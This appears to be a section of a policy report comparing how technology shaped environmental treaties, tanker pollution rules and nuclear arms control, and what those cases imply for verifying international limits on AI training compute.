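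A second method also found an increase, but a smaller one, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Dugoua treated all 14 substitutes as one and compared them with a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of other pollutants that matched their earlier history. Using this method, Dugoua estimated that the whole group gained 84 additional patents a year (an increase of 135 per cent) and 49 additional articles (177 per cent). The first method gives 294 additional patents a year for the group, partly because it counts a patent again for every substitute it mentions. Correcting for this would roughly halve the figure, but it would still be well above 84.

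The timing of the patents suggests that firms invented most substitutes after the treaty, rather than inventing them earlier and keeping them secret until it created a market. Firms with secret inventions would have had good reason to file immediately after the signing, before a competitor did, but monthly filings rose gradually instead of peaking suddenly. DuPont and Allied, another American chemical company, did apply within weeks for some patents that others later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start, but most of their patents came after 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after the treaty, 87 per cent had never done so before, although the established firms still filed 57 per cent of the patents.

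Firms do not seem to have been simply responding to customers' concern about the ozone hole. Dugoua identified six substitutes with uses that consumers don't see, such as industrial chillers and precision cleaning, and patents on almost all of them also rose sharply.

This does not fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of the science. The comparison pollutants were unrelated to ozone, so they cannot show how firms would have reacted to the 1988 findings without a treaty. The evidence may have led firms to expect tougher national laws. The estimates also include the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and the laws that implemented them, so they are better read as the effect of the whole ozone regime than of the 1987 signing. The peer-reviewed version, Dugoua (2025), still concludes that the protocol increased innovation.

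Other research suggests that new technology played a smaller part. Calel, in *Adopt or Innovate*, cites a 2012 study by Taylor of programmes that let firms trade permits to pollute, including one for ozone-depleting substances. The reductions came mainly from readily available techniques, and firms developed very little new technology. These findings can be reconciled with Dugoua's, because Taylor studied how firms reduced emissions, while Dugoua counts research on particular chemicals. Dugoua also attributes the rapid early fall in CFC production to recycling, efficiency and substitutes that already suited some uses. A patent does not show whether anyone used the invention or how much pollution it prevented.

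In the most plausible account, which Dugoua proposes, existing techniques made the first agreement possible, and the agreement then encouraged the research that made stricter ones affordable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose governments will accept a cost of up to 3 for every tonne of CFCs they give up. Eliminating the first half of their use costs 1 a tonne and eliminating the second half costs 6, so they agree to a 50 per cent cut. If firms then develop substitutes that lower the cost of the second half to 2.5, governments can agree to eliminate the rest.

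The sequence depends on what firms expect. Firms that could meet a 50 per cent target by recycling would have little reason to invest in new chemicals unless they expected stricter limits. The Montreal targets were modest, but the trade restrictions made them credible, and firms could reasonably expect the limits to tighten. A weak agreement without trade restrictions or the prospect of tighter limits might have produced little more than recycling.

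### Harm from the substitutes

The substitutes helped protect the ozone layer but contributed to climate change. HCFCs still contain chlorine and do some damage to the ozone layer, so the parties added them to the list of controlled substances in 1992. HFCs contain no chlorine, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, HFC-134a warms the climate roughly 1,400 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. It was among the most promising substitutes in the late 1980s, and patents mentioning it rose from about one a year before the protocol to about 30.

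It was still an improvement on CFC-12, the refrigerant it often replaced, which damages the ozone layer and causes several times more warming per kilogram. However, demand for cooling kept growing. Scientists had assessed the health and environmental effects of twelve candidate substitutes by the end of 1988, but they could not determine from such an assessment how much of each chemical the world would eventually use.

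In October 2016, in Kigali, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to reduce HFCs by more than 80 per cent over about three decades. The Kigali Amendment added HFCs to the protocol, with its existing reporting, trade restrictions and fund, so the parties didn't need a new institution even though HFCs threaten the climate rather than the ozone layer. A treaty that promotes a substitute needs some procedure for restricting it later if it proves harmful.

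### Two rules for oil tankers

The parties to the Montreal Protocol limited ozone-depleting substances directly. Governments trying to reduce oil pollution from ships limited discharges and set equipment standards. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) used these two types of rules to study why states and companies comply with treaties.

After delivering its cargo, an oil tanker filled some of its tanks with seawater for stability and washed out others. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, and the captain dumped the mixture before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the leftover oil at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. Tankers deliberately discharged a million tons or more each year this way, about twice as much as they spilled in accidents.

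MARPOL barred captains from discharging visible oil within 50 miles of the coast, or more than 60 litres per mile farther out. It also limited a tanker's total discharge on a voyage to one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity, which would cut the average tanker's discharge from 400 tons to less than 7.

The other rule required equipment. Segregated ballast tanks keep ballast water out of the tanks that carry oil. Crude oil washing cleans the tanks with the cargo instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

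Owners had a financial reason to prefer the discharge limits to the equipment rule. Careful operation could save $17,000 a voyage by retaining oil that the ship would otherwise have lost. The segregated tanks required by the equipment rule added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no financial benefit to the owner. Most shipping states objected to the rule and accepted it largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

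Yet Mitchell describes compliance with the equipment rule as "dramatically higher". He argues that both rules gave owners strong economic incentives to cheat. Both also applied to the same countries over the same period, so he attributes the difference to how governments could enforce them.

Aircraft or naval patrols had to find the ship during a discharge, which lasts a few hours and often happens far from land. Only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute a violation of the 60-litre limit. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could detect breaches of the total limit, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil. But these inspections required effort from states that did not necessarily suffer the pollution. The countries that cared most about the sea often had little power to regulate shipping, and countries with large shipping industries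 had little interest in doing so.

A ship that lacks required equipment remains in violation, so an inspector can detect the problem in any port or while the ship is still under construction. Governments could keep their costs down by relying on institutions that already dealt with ships. They could also detain a tanker until it no longer threatened the marine environment. Detention is a more credible penalty than a distant prosecution because the ship earns nothing while it waits. In a companion paper, Mitchell (1994) adds that the successful rules took advantage of differences in what states wanted and were able to do, and did not need every government to be equally committed.

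The equipment also prevented violations. Once a ship had separate ballast tanks, its ballast water no longer mixed with oil, so the captain had no oily ballast to dump. In the model from the previous section, the discharge rule depended on raising the chance of detection and the penalty. The equipment rule raised both and also removed much of the opportunity to cheat.

Other kinds of equipment give less assurance. Ships also carry organisms between oceans in their ballast water, and regulators require treatment systems that kill them. Chen and several co-authors argue in *Why ballast water rules approve systems but do not police discharges*, a trade-press opinion article, that authorities check whether the system is approved but do not ensure that the discharged water is clean. A treatment system can be installed but work badly, so its certificate is weaker evidence than a separate tank.

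Equipment rules also affect what engineers try to improve. American regulations required new power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. According to *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001), plant-level data show that the requirement encouraged inventions that made scrubbers cheaper to run, but provide little evidence that inventions from before 1990 made scrubbers more effective at removing pollution. Operators had a reason to lower the cost of compliance but little reason to do better than the rule required. A standard can therefore preserve an early technology's weaknesses unless regulators raise it over time.

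Mitchell's comparison is unusually good evidence because so much was the same for both rules. It is weaker evidence of how an equipment standard would perform elsewhere. In a later article, *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, Mitchell warns that anyone comparing treaties must pay close attention to differences between the problems they address.

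### Cheap solar power and the climate agreements

The first binding climate targets resembled the discharge rule more than the equipment rule. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012. Each country could choose how to meet its target. Developing countries had no binding limits, and the United States never ratified the agreement.

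The Kyoto Protocol had no trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent of it as a penalty, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target or by leaving, as Canada did. The parties also had no cheap substitute for fossil fuels, which supplied most of the world's energy. Cutting emissions would have affected almost every industry, whereas CFCs were a small part of the chemical business.

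Solar power was then far too expensive to fill this gap. Its price later fell so much because governments kept supporting it. Sandberg notes that the early supporters worried mainly about fossil fuels running out, and that pollution and climate change became strong motives later. The United States funded much of the early research. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed producers a high price for solar electricity, funded through consumers' bills. The German surcharge for all renewable power reached almost 7 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017. Chinese manufacturers, with state support, then expanded production enormously.

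These buyers and taxpayers paid for a benefit that spread to the rest of the world. Each doubling of cumulative volume cut module prices by about 20 per cent, and the doublings came quickly because sales grew rapidly. No climate treaty organised this, although the climate negotiations may have strengthened political support for it. A few countries steered the technology without waiting for general agreement. Some economists have proposed treaties built around joint research, under which countries would share such costs more deliberately.

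In 2024, electricity from new large solar plants cost a global average of 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, 41 per cent less than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative, according to figures the International Renewable Energy Agency published in July 2025. Prices may not keep falling. China ended the tax rebate on its solar exports in April 2026, after a long period in which manufacturers had sold at very low prices.

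Climate commitments have tightened much less than the price of renewable power has fallen. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. In 2023 governments agreed to work towards tripling the world's renewable power capacity by 2030, a goal that would have been hard to imagine at the old prices. In September 2025 China, the largest producer of solar panels, announced its first absolute target for reducing emissions, a cut of 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. The target is modest given how fast China is installing solar power.

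The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. At the climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, more than 80 countries supported a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the final decision did not include one. That month, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 °C this century if countries carried out all their pledges, and by 2.8 °C under existing policies. Its estimates a year earlier were 2.6 to 2.8 °C and 3.1 °C, respectively. Changes in method accounted for about 0.1 °C of the decrease, and the agency expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1 °C.

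Cheap clean energy has therefore made some commitments easier, but the evidence that it caused states to tighten them is weak. China may have set its target mainly because it expected its emissions to fall anyway. This is close to Barrett's theory, in which states promise what they would have done without a treaty. Solar power also needs storage to supply electricity at night, and it can't directly replace coal in a steelworks or fuel in an airliner. Countries can add solar power and still burn as much coal as before, and the possibility of removing carbon from the air later gives some of them another reason to delay. Global emissions rose by 2.3 per cent in 2024 despite the low price of clean energy.

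### How AI compares

People who bought refrigerators wanted to keep food cold and didn't care which chemical did it, so a substitute with similar properties could provide nearly all the benefit of a CFC. AI has substitutes like this for particular tasks. For example, a system built only to predict protein structures may serve a biologist well. But many companies and governments want frontier AI because it is general, and some of the danger comes from that same generality. If they were limited to narrow systems, they would have more reason to break an agreement than CFC users had.

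A few companies develop the most capable AI models and make the chips used to train them, much as a few companies made most CFCs. This reduces the number of parties that governments have to persuade or inspect. But DuPont could give up a product that brought in about 2 per cent of its revenue and sell the replacement to many of the same customers, while a strict limit on frontier AI would threaten most of the income of a company whose main business is developing it. Such a company might more readily accept a required safety technology, provided its competitors had to pay for it too.

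Trade restrictions could also work for AI, because advanced chips and the machines that make them come from few suppliers. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions were effective because its parties controlled a large market that outsiders needed. An AI agreement would have much less leverage if either the United States or China stayed out, since that country could support a large AI industry of its own.

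The tanker case suggests writing rules about things that stay in place long enough to inspect. Data centres and their chips meet this condition better than a model's behaviour, which may change with a new instruction or further training. But finding the right chip does not establish that the model running on it is safe. Separate ballast tanks physically prevented a particular kind of pollution, and no known safety technology offers comparable protection for AI in general. Most existing AI safeguards are more like scrubbers or ballast treatment systems, which the operator has to keep working. Safeguards on open-weight models are even harder to maintain, because anyone with a copy may be able to remove them.

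Under Sandberg's conditions for a successful technological fix, people need fairly uncontroversial criteria for judging whether the fix works, and research helps most when it improves a standardised technology that already exists. Chemists could measure the chlorine in a proposed refrigerant and test it in equipment similar to what was already in use. Researchers have no comparably accepted measure of whether a highly capable AI system is aligned, so negotiators would find it harder to write a safety standard and to tell whether a new method met it.

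The most important difference may be how much time there is to tighten the rules. CFCs and oil cause damage as they accumulate, so parties could start with a partial limit, tolerate some violations and tighten the rules as technology improved. They agreed to phase out CFCs three years after the Montreal Protocol, but took 29 years to agree to reduce HFCs. A modest AI agreement could also create demand for safety technology and make a stricter agreement possible later. But a dangerous system could arrive before the stricter agreement, so the first one would need limits strong enough to prevent that.

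## Detection, safer fuel and weapon locks in nuclear arms control

Nuclear weapons are a harder case than refrigerants or oil tankers, because governments depended on them for security and expected their rivals to cheat. Three technologies might still have made agreements easier to reach. Seismology could detect secret tests, new reactor fuel could replace material usable in bombs, and coded locks could stop people from using warheads without permission.

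### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the ground much as an earthquake does. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, estimate that about 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur each year. A monitoring network has to detect the waves, match the recordings from different stations, locate the event and identify it.

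When experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958, they accepted only one method of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground upward at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the first movement should be downward at some stations. This "first motion" test proved very unreliable because the wave often emerges gradually from background noise, with no clear first movement.

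A better method compares body waves, which travel through the Earth's deep interior, with surface waves, which travel along its surface. Explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with body waves of the same size. An explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would be expected to reach about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times smaller. A 1971 study of Nevada found a smaller average gap of 0.8 units, or a factor of about six, which was still enough to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

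Analysts don't need this comparison for about 90 per cent of events with a magnitude of at least 4.5. These are either deeper than 30 kilometres or well out to sea, so analysts can classify them as earthquakes from their location alone. Seismologists were only beginning to publish the surface-wave method in 1963, too late to influence that year's treaty.

### Why the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests

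The experts in Geneva had data from just one fully contained underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton American RAINIER explosion of 1957. They disagreed about how many monitoring posts a test ban would need. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110, while American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The two sides settled on a British design with 160 to 170 posts on land, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious events that the posts could not identify.

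The compromise soon weakened. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that new tests had raised the estimated threshold from five kilotons to 20. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the true number was approximately zero.

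Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation identified another difficulty when he calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times smaller. An American panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about an agreement would pay people to find ways around it. The research was still useful, because a treaty with an undiscovered loophole would have given false reassurance.

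The dispute then narrowed to the number of inspections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to between eight and ten, but the Soviet government would accept only two or three and regarded any more than that as an opportunity for spying. Even if the two governments had agreed on a number, a comprehensive ban might still have failed because it appeared to lack the necessary support in the US Senate.

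The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where states could detect them without entering each other's territory. It set up no inspections, and weapons designers could test underground instead. American scientists had developed contained underground testing in the late 1950s, largely because of concern about radioactive fallout, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground programme a condition of their support for the treaty. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

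### What the Vela programme paid for

The US Department of Defense started Vela, its research programme on detecting nuclear tests, in September 1959. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists its goals as lowering the detection threshold, identifying explosions effectively, and developing techniques for on-site inspection. Seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million a year, and the government spent roughly that much.

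The money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations and for groups of seismometers designed to detect Soviet tests. Researchers found that instruments in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly against the background noise. The programme also studied ways to hide a test. One project planned to build a cavity for a 100-ton explosion for $3.2 million, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction. This suggests that hiding a test this way would be difficult even for a state that did not need to dig in secret.

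Another part of Vela developed satellites. According to Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, the first of 12 was launched in 1963, and the satellites carried sensors for the gamma rays, neutrons and X-rays that a nuclear test emits. They made the treaty easier to check, but governments had signed it before the first pair reached orbit that October.

Seismic research changed what the United States was willing to sign. Estimates from old records put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 at about 100 a year. Better data reduced this to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. In August 1962 American negotiators said they could accept fewer inspections than the 12 to 20 they had proposed. This narrowed the gap between the two sides, but the Soviet Union still objected to having any foreign inspectors.

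Later events also suggest that detection was not the only obstacle. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. But governments took almost 30 more years to agree on the text of a comprehensive ban. Both superpowers still wanted to test new weapons.

Better science could also have exposed an unfair bargain. In 1960 both governments were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, although they disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. American experts thought this magnitude corresponded to about 20 kilotons. Seismologists later related magnitude *m* to yield *Y*, in kilotons, at the main test site in each country:

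- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
- Eastern Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A seismic magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons at the American test site and 2.5 kilotons at the Soviet one, because the two sites have different geology. Setting the same magnitude limit for both countries would therefore have allowed American tests about four times as powerful as Soviet ones.

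### The 1996 treaty and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring system has 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that supply data on request. Other stations detect sound waves in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive material.

The primary seismic network is designed to detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. By the two formulas above, that corresponds to an explosion of about 150 tons in Nevada or 25 tons in eastern Kazakhstan. These figures extrapolate from larger tests and assume that the bomb is packed tightly into the rock. Testing in a cavity that reduced the apparent yield tenfold would raise the thresholds to about 1,500 and 250 tons. A state might therefore hide a very small test, but it would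 struggle to hide the larger tests that are most useful for developing powerful new weapons. The system detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which probably had a yield of less than a kiloton.

The treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several have refused. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. India objected that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm, and better seismology could not resolve that disagreement.

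In the United States, the technical and political objections were harder to separate. When the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, opponents doubted that monitors would detect very small tests and feared that the country might need to test again to keep its weapons reliable. The Clinton administration had funded computer simulations and laboratory experiments as a substitute for testing to address the second concern. It considered them sufficient, but too few senators agreed.

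States cannot request on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. The monitoring makes secret testing riskier, although established nuclear powers also have less need to test because they have proven designs.

### Replacing weapon-usable reactor fuel

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments, testing materials and making medical isotopes. Many used highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the uranium is the readily fissile isotope uranium-235. Some used fuel enriched to about 90 per cent, which is suitable for a bomb. In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert reactors that used highly enriched uranium to low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235.

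Converting reactors to less enriched fuel meant developing denser fuel materials. Replacing 90 per cent enriched uranium with fuel just below the 20 per cent limit takes about four and a half times as much uranium to supply the same amount of uranium-235. The additional uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, so the reactor also needs slightly more uranium-235. Engineers had to fit all this uranium into fuel elements of much the same size.

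Researchers first qualified two low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuels that suited many reactors, one made with uranium silicide and the other with uranium and zirconium hydride. More demanding reactor designs need alloys of uranium and molybdenum. To qualify a fuel, researchers irradiate samples to check how the material behaves, compile the results and apply for regulatory approval. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* describes one such fuel as being in its final tests before that application.

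Converting one facility can take years of work in several countries. According to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), two of the three cores at Kyoto University needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel. A South Korean institute made the alloy powder, and a French company pressed it and enclosed it in aluminium. The collaboration took a decade, and the facility had not operated since 2021.

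The "111th" in the title counts conversions and verified closures since 1978. It probably includes the five medical isotope plants that NNSA lists separately from 104 reactors in its other account. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) reports that the programme's budget request for 2015 identified 200 reactors, of which 88 had converted or closed. If the list has stayed about the same, slightly more than half of the reactors on it have now converted or closed.

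Some of these reactors closed rather than switching to new fuel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors* reports an International Atomic Energy Agency count of 71 reactors converted and 28 closed. Another 72 were still using highly enriched uranium, in many cases for scientific reasons. Closing or converting a reactor also leaves old fuel to remove. The United States and its partners finished removing it from Venezuela's closed RV-1 reactor only in 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA, EM team up to move spent fuel from Venezuela reactor* (2026).

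Conversion has stalled at some of the most powerful research reactors in the United States, Belgium, France and Germany because no approved low-enriched fuel can maintain their performance. Under an older schedule in *Reactor conversions need time not more money* (Physics Today), the last of six American reactors would convert in 2032. In Kazakhstan, engineers were still developing fuel for the IGR reactor in January 2026 (National Nuclear Center of the Republic of Kazakhstan, *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program*, 2026). Politics has also delayed conversion. In 2016 Russia, which has many of the remaining reactors, ended an agreement with the United States to study converting some of them.

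The new fuels affected what governments and operators would promise. Under a 1992 American law, a foreign reactor could generally receive highly enriched uranium from the United States only if no suitable low-enriched fuel existed, the United States was developing one, and the operator agreed to convert when it became available. Operators could accept this because they would not have to shut down in the meantime. The rule had less influence over reactors with another supplier. Germany's FRM II, for example, started up in 2004 on highly enriched uranium from Russia.

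No treaty bans civilian use of highly enriched uranium, and the conversion programme does not cover warheads or naval reactors. It has reduced the amount of material that terrorists might steal or a government might divert, without requiring the nuclear powers to give up any weapons.

### Coded locks on warheads

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that blocks the arming circuit until someone enters the correct code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The lock protects against thieves and against soldiers or allies who act without permission, but it does not prevent an attack that a government has ordered.

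American weapons at allied bases in Europe were the first concern. Members of Congress who visited in 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs, with little more than a single American sentry to stop them from taking off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries.

The United States was slow to put coded locks on the rest of its nuclear weapons, even though it needed no other country's consent. Commanders feared that a missing code or a broken communications link would stop them from firing in a war. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some short-range weapons still had no lock. The Navy held out longer because weapons on a submarine are hard to steal and the crew can be hard to reach by radio. A government review in 1994 called for coded controls on all American nuclear weapon systems, including submarines,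 by 1997. Britain has relied instead on the discipline of its submarine crews, who can launch without a code from shore.

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the basic idea of the locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar controls. This was an unusual case in which a state became safer if its rival copied a military technology, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans. Knowing that the locks existed would not help anyone open them. Soviet engineers developed their own locks, but it isn't clear how much the American example influenced them.

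Sharing the hardware is harder because a lock deep inside a warhead can reveal how the warhead works. In 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that the Bush administration had helped Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons but decided it could not legally share permissive action links. Pakistani officials also suspected that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

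There is little evidence that the locks changed any treaty. In 1971 the superpowers agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but each could decide what improvements were necessary. The agreement did not require locks or allow either side to inspect the other's. Locks may have contributed indirectly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids nuclear powers to transfer control of their weapons. The locks made it more credible that American bombs in West Germany remained under American control, which mattered to the Soviet Union.

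### Weapons without a substitute

Underground testing made the 1963 treaty acceptable to American military leaders, and low-enriched fuel allowed reactor operators to give up bomb-grade uranium. More broadly, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when they had no ready military substitute for it. Smaller states have accepted such restrictions, but they could often rely on a major power for protection.

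The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 partly supports the claim. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that biological weapons could harm the side using them and that nuclear weapons were a better substitute. They quote British analysts who thought biological weapons would add almost no deterrence beyond that of the hydrogen bomb. The parties did not think verification was possible, but they signed without it because a violation would not critically threaten their security.

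However, after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union built a huge secret biological weapons programme, even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads. Having nuclear weapons as a substitute helps to explain why it signed the treaty, but did not make it comply.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 visit both military sites and chemical plants. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the convention as a precedent for international verification, but do not examine it as a possible exception to their claim. It probably isn't an exception, because nuclear and conventional weapons could do most of what chemical weapons did, and masks and protective suits had made gas less effective against a prepared army. But the inspections count against their further statement that major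 powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring, since states with good substitutes have sometimes accepted a great deal of it.

Missile defence is the hardest case for the claim. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 initially allowed each superpower two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as a limit on deploying systems that would not have changed the strategic balance, and point out that the United States withdrew once the technology began to look viable. But the treaty lasted for 30 years and was stricter than this suggests, since it also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

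No other technology could intercept a missile in flight, although each side could still deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. The treaty fits the claim if retaliation counts as a substitute for missile defence, but looks more like an exception if a substitute must also be able to intercept missiles. Even then it is a weaker exception, because the early defences worked poorly. Emery-Xu and colleagues need a stricter definition, because without one almost any weapon that a state gives up will seem replaceable or unimportant afterwards.

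Their evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that major powers restrict weapons when they expect to lose little by doing so. This resembles Barrett's theory about environmental treaties. Few military technologies have been both powerful and irreplaceable, so the lack of a precedent for restricting one is weak evidence that doing so would be impossible.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether verified limits on advanced AI would be more feasible than restricting the technology to a few states or giving an international body a monopoly. They suggest that limits may be easiest to introduce before any country has a large lead, because the leader would then have less to give up. But negotiators would have to act while still unsure how useful the technology would become and whether anything else could replace it.

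## Technology for verifying agreements on AI

Training an AI model produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test. From outside, a data centre used to train a forbidden model can look just like one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to rely on the chips, records of what the chips did, and the people who work with them.

### What inspectors would have to check

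Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are computing, and how much computation went into a training run. If the agreement required safety evaluations, inspectors would also need to know that the results came from the same model the developer later released.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declared from undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors confirm that a model came from the training run the operator describes and that it meets the rules. They must also rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so near-perfect monitoring of declared chips would be of little use if the state could hide enough others.

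*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they concentrate on chips already under monitoring, with less attention to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. One of the eight, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines inspectors and cameras with chip registers, monitoring devices and cryptographic records of training, but does not specify the limit on compute. Four of the other proposals would prohibit training runs above a fixed limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP across the proposals. The limits differ so much partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

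### What hidden chips could do

Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Training never keeps chips fully busy, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of their peak. Together they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

In 90 days, these chips would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, the chips would reach the limit in about 29 days.

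Now suppose the country declares 90,000 chips and hides the other 10,000. The hidden chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming they work together efficiently and never break down, so inspectors would have more than nine months to find them. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years, so the parties could reasonably ignore it at first.

The sooner inspectors catch a violation, the less the violator gains. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple model of when states would keep an agreement. In the model, an agreement is stable if a violator would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, if states think an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if they value winning no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. A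 rough calculation gives a similar result. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, a violation is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. At those values a state would be almost indifferent between keeping the agreement and violating it, and faster detection would make compliance the better choice.

### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 290 days to train on 10,000 hidden chips today would take about 96 days on the same chips a year from now.

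Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly efficiency gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the yearly gain was about fourfold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Days needed now | Days needed after one year | Days needed after two years |
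|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 290 | 160 | 88 |
| 3 times | 290 | 96 | 32 |
| 5.3 times | 290 | 55 | 10 |

After a year of threefold progress, the same model would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the limit of 10²⁶, so the country could train it openly on its 90,000 declared chips in about 11 days. To keep restricting the same capability, the parties would have to cut the limit to a third every year. After three years, even a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could train the model in 107 days, so inspectors would have to look for clusters they had been able to ignore. Automated AI research could speed all of this up.

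Scher, Abecassis and colleagues try to allow for this progress in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were trained with several times the proposed maximum. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. On the assumptions of the example above, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule leaves a wide margin for better algorithms.

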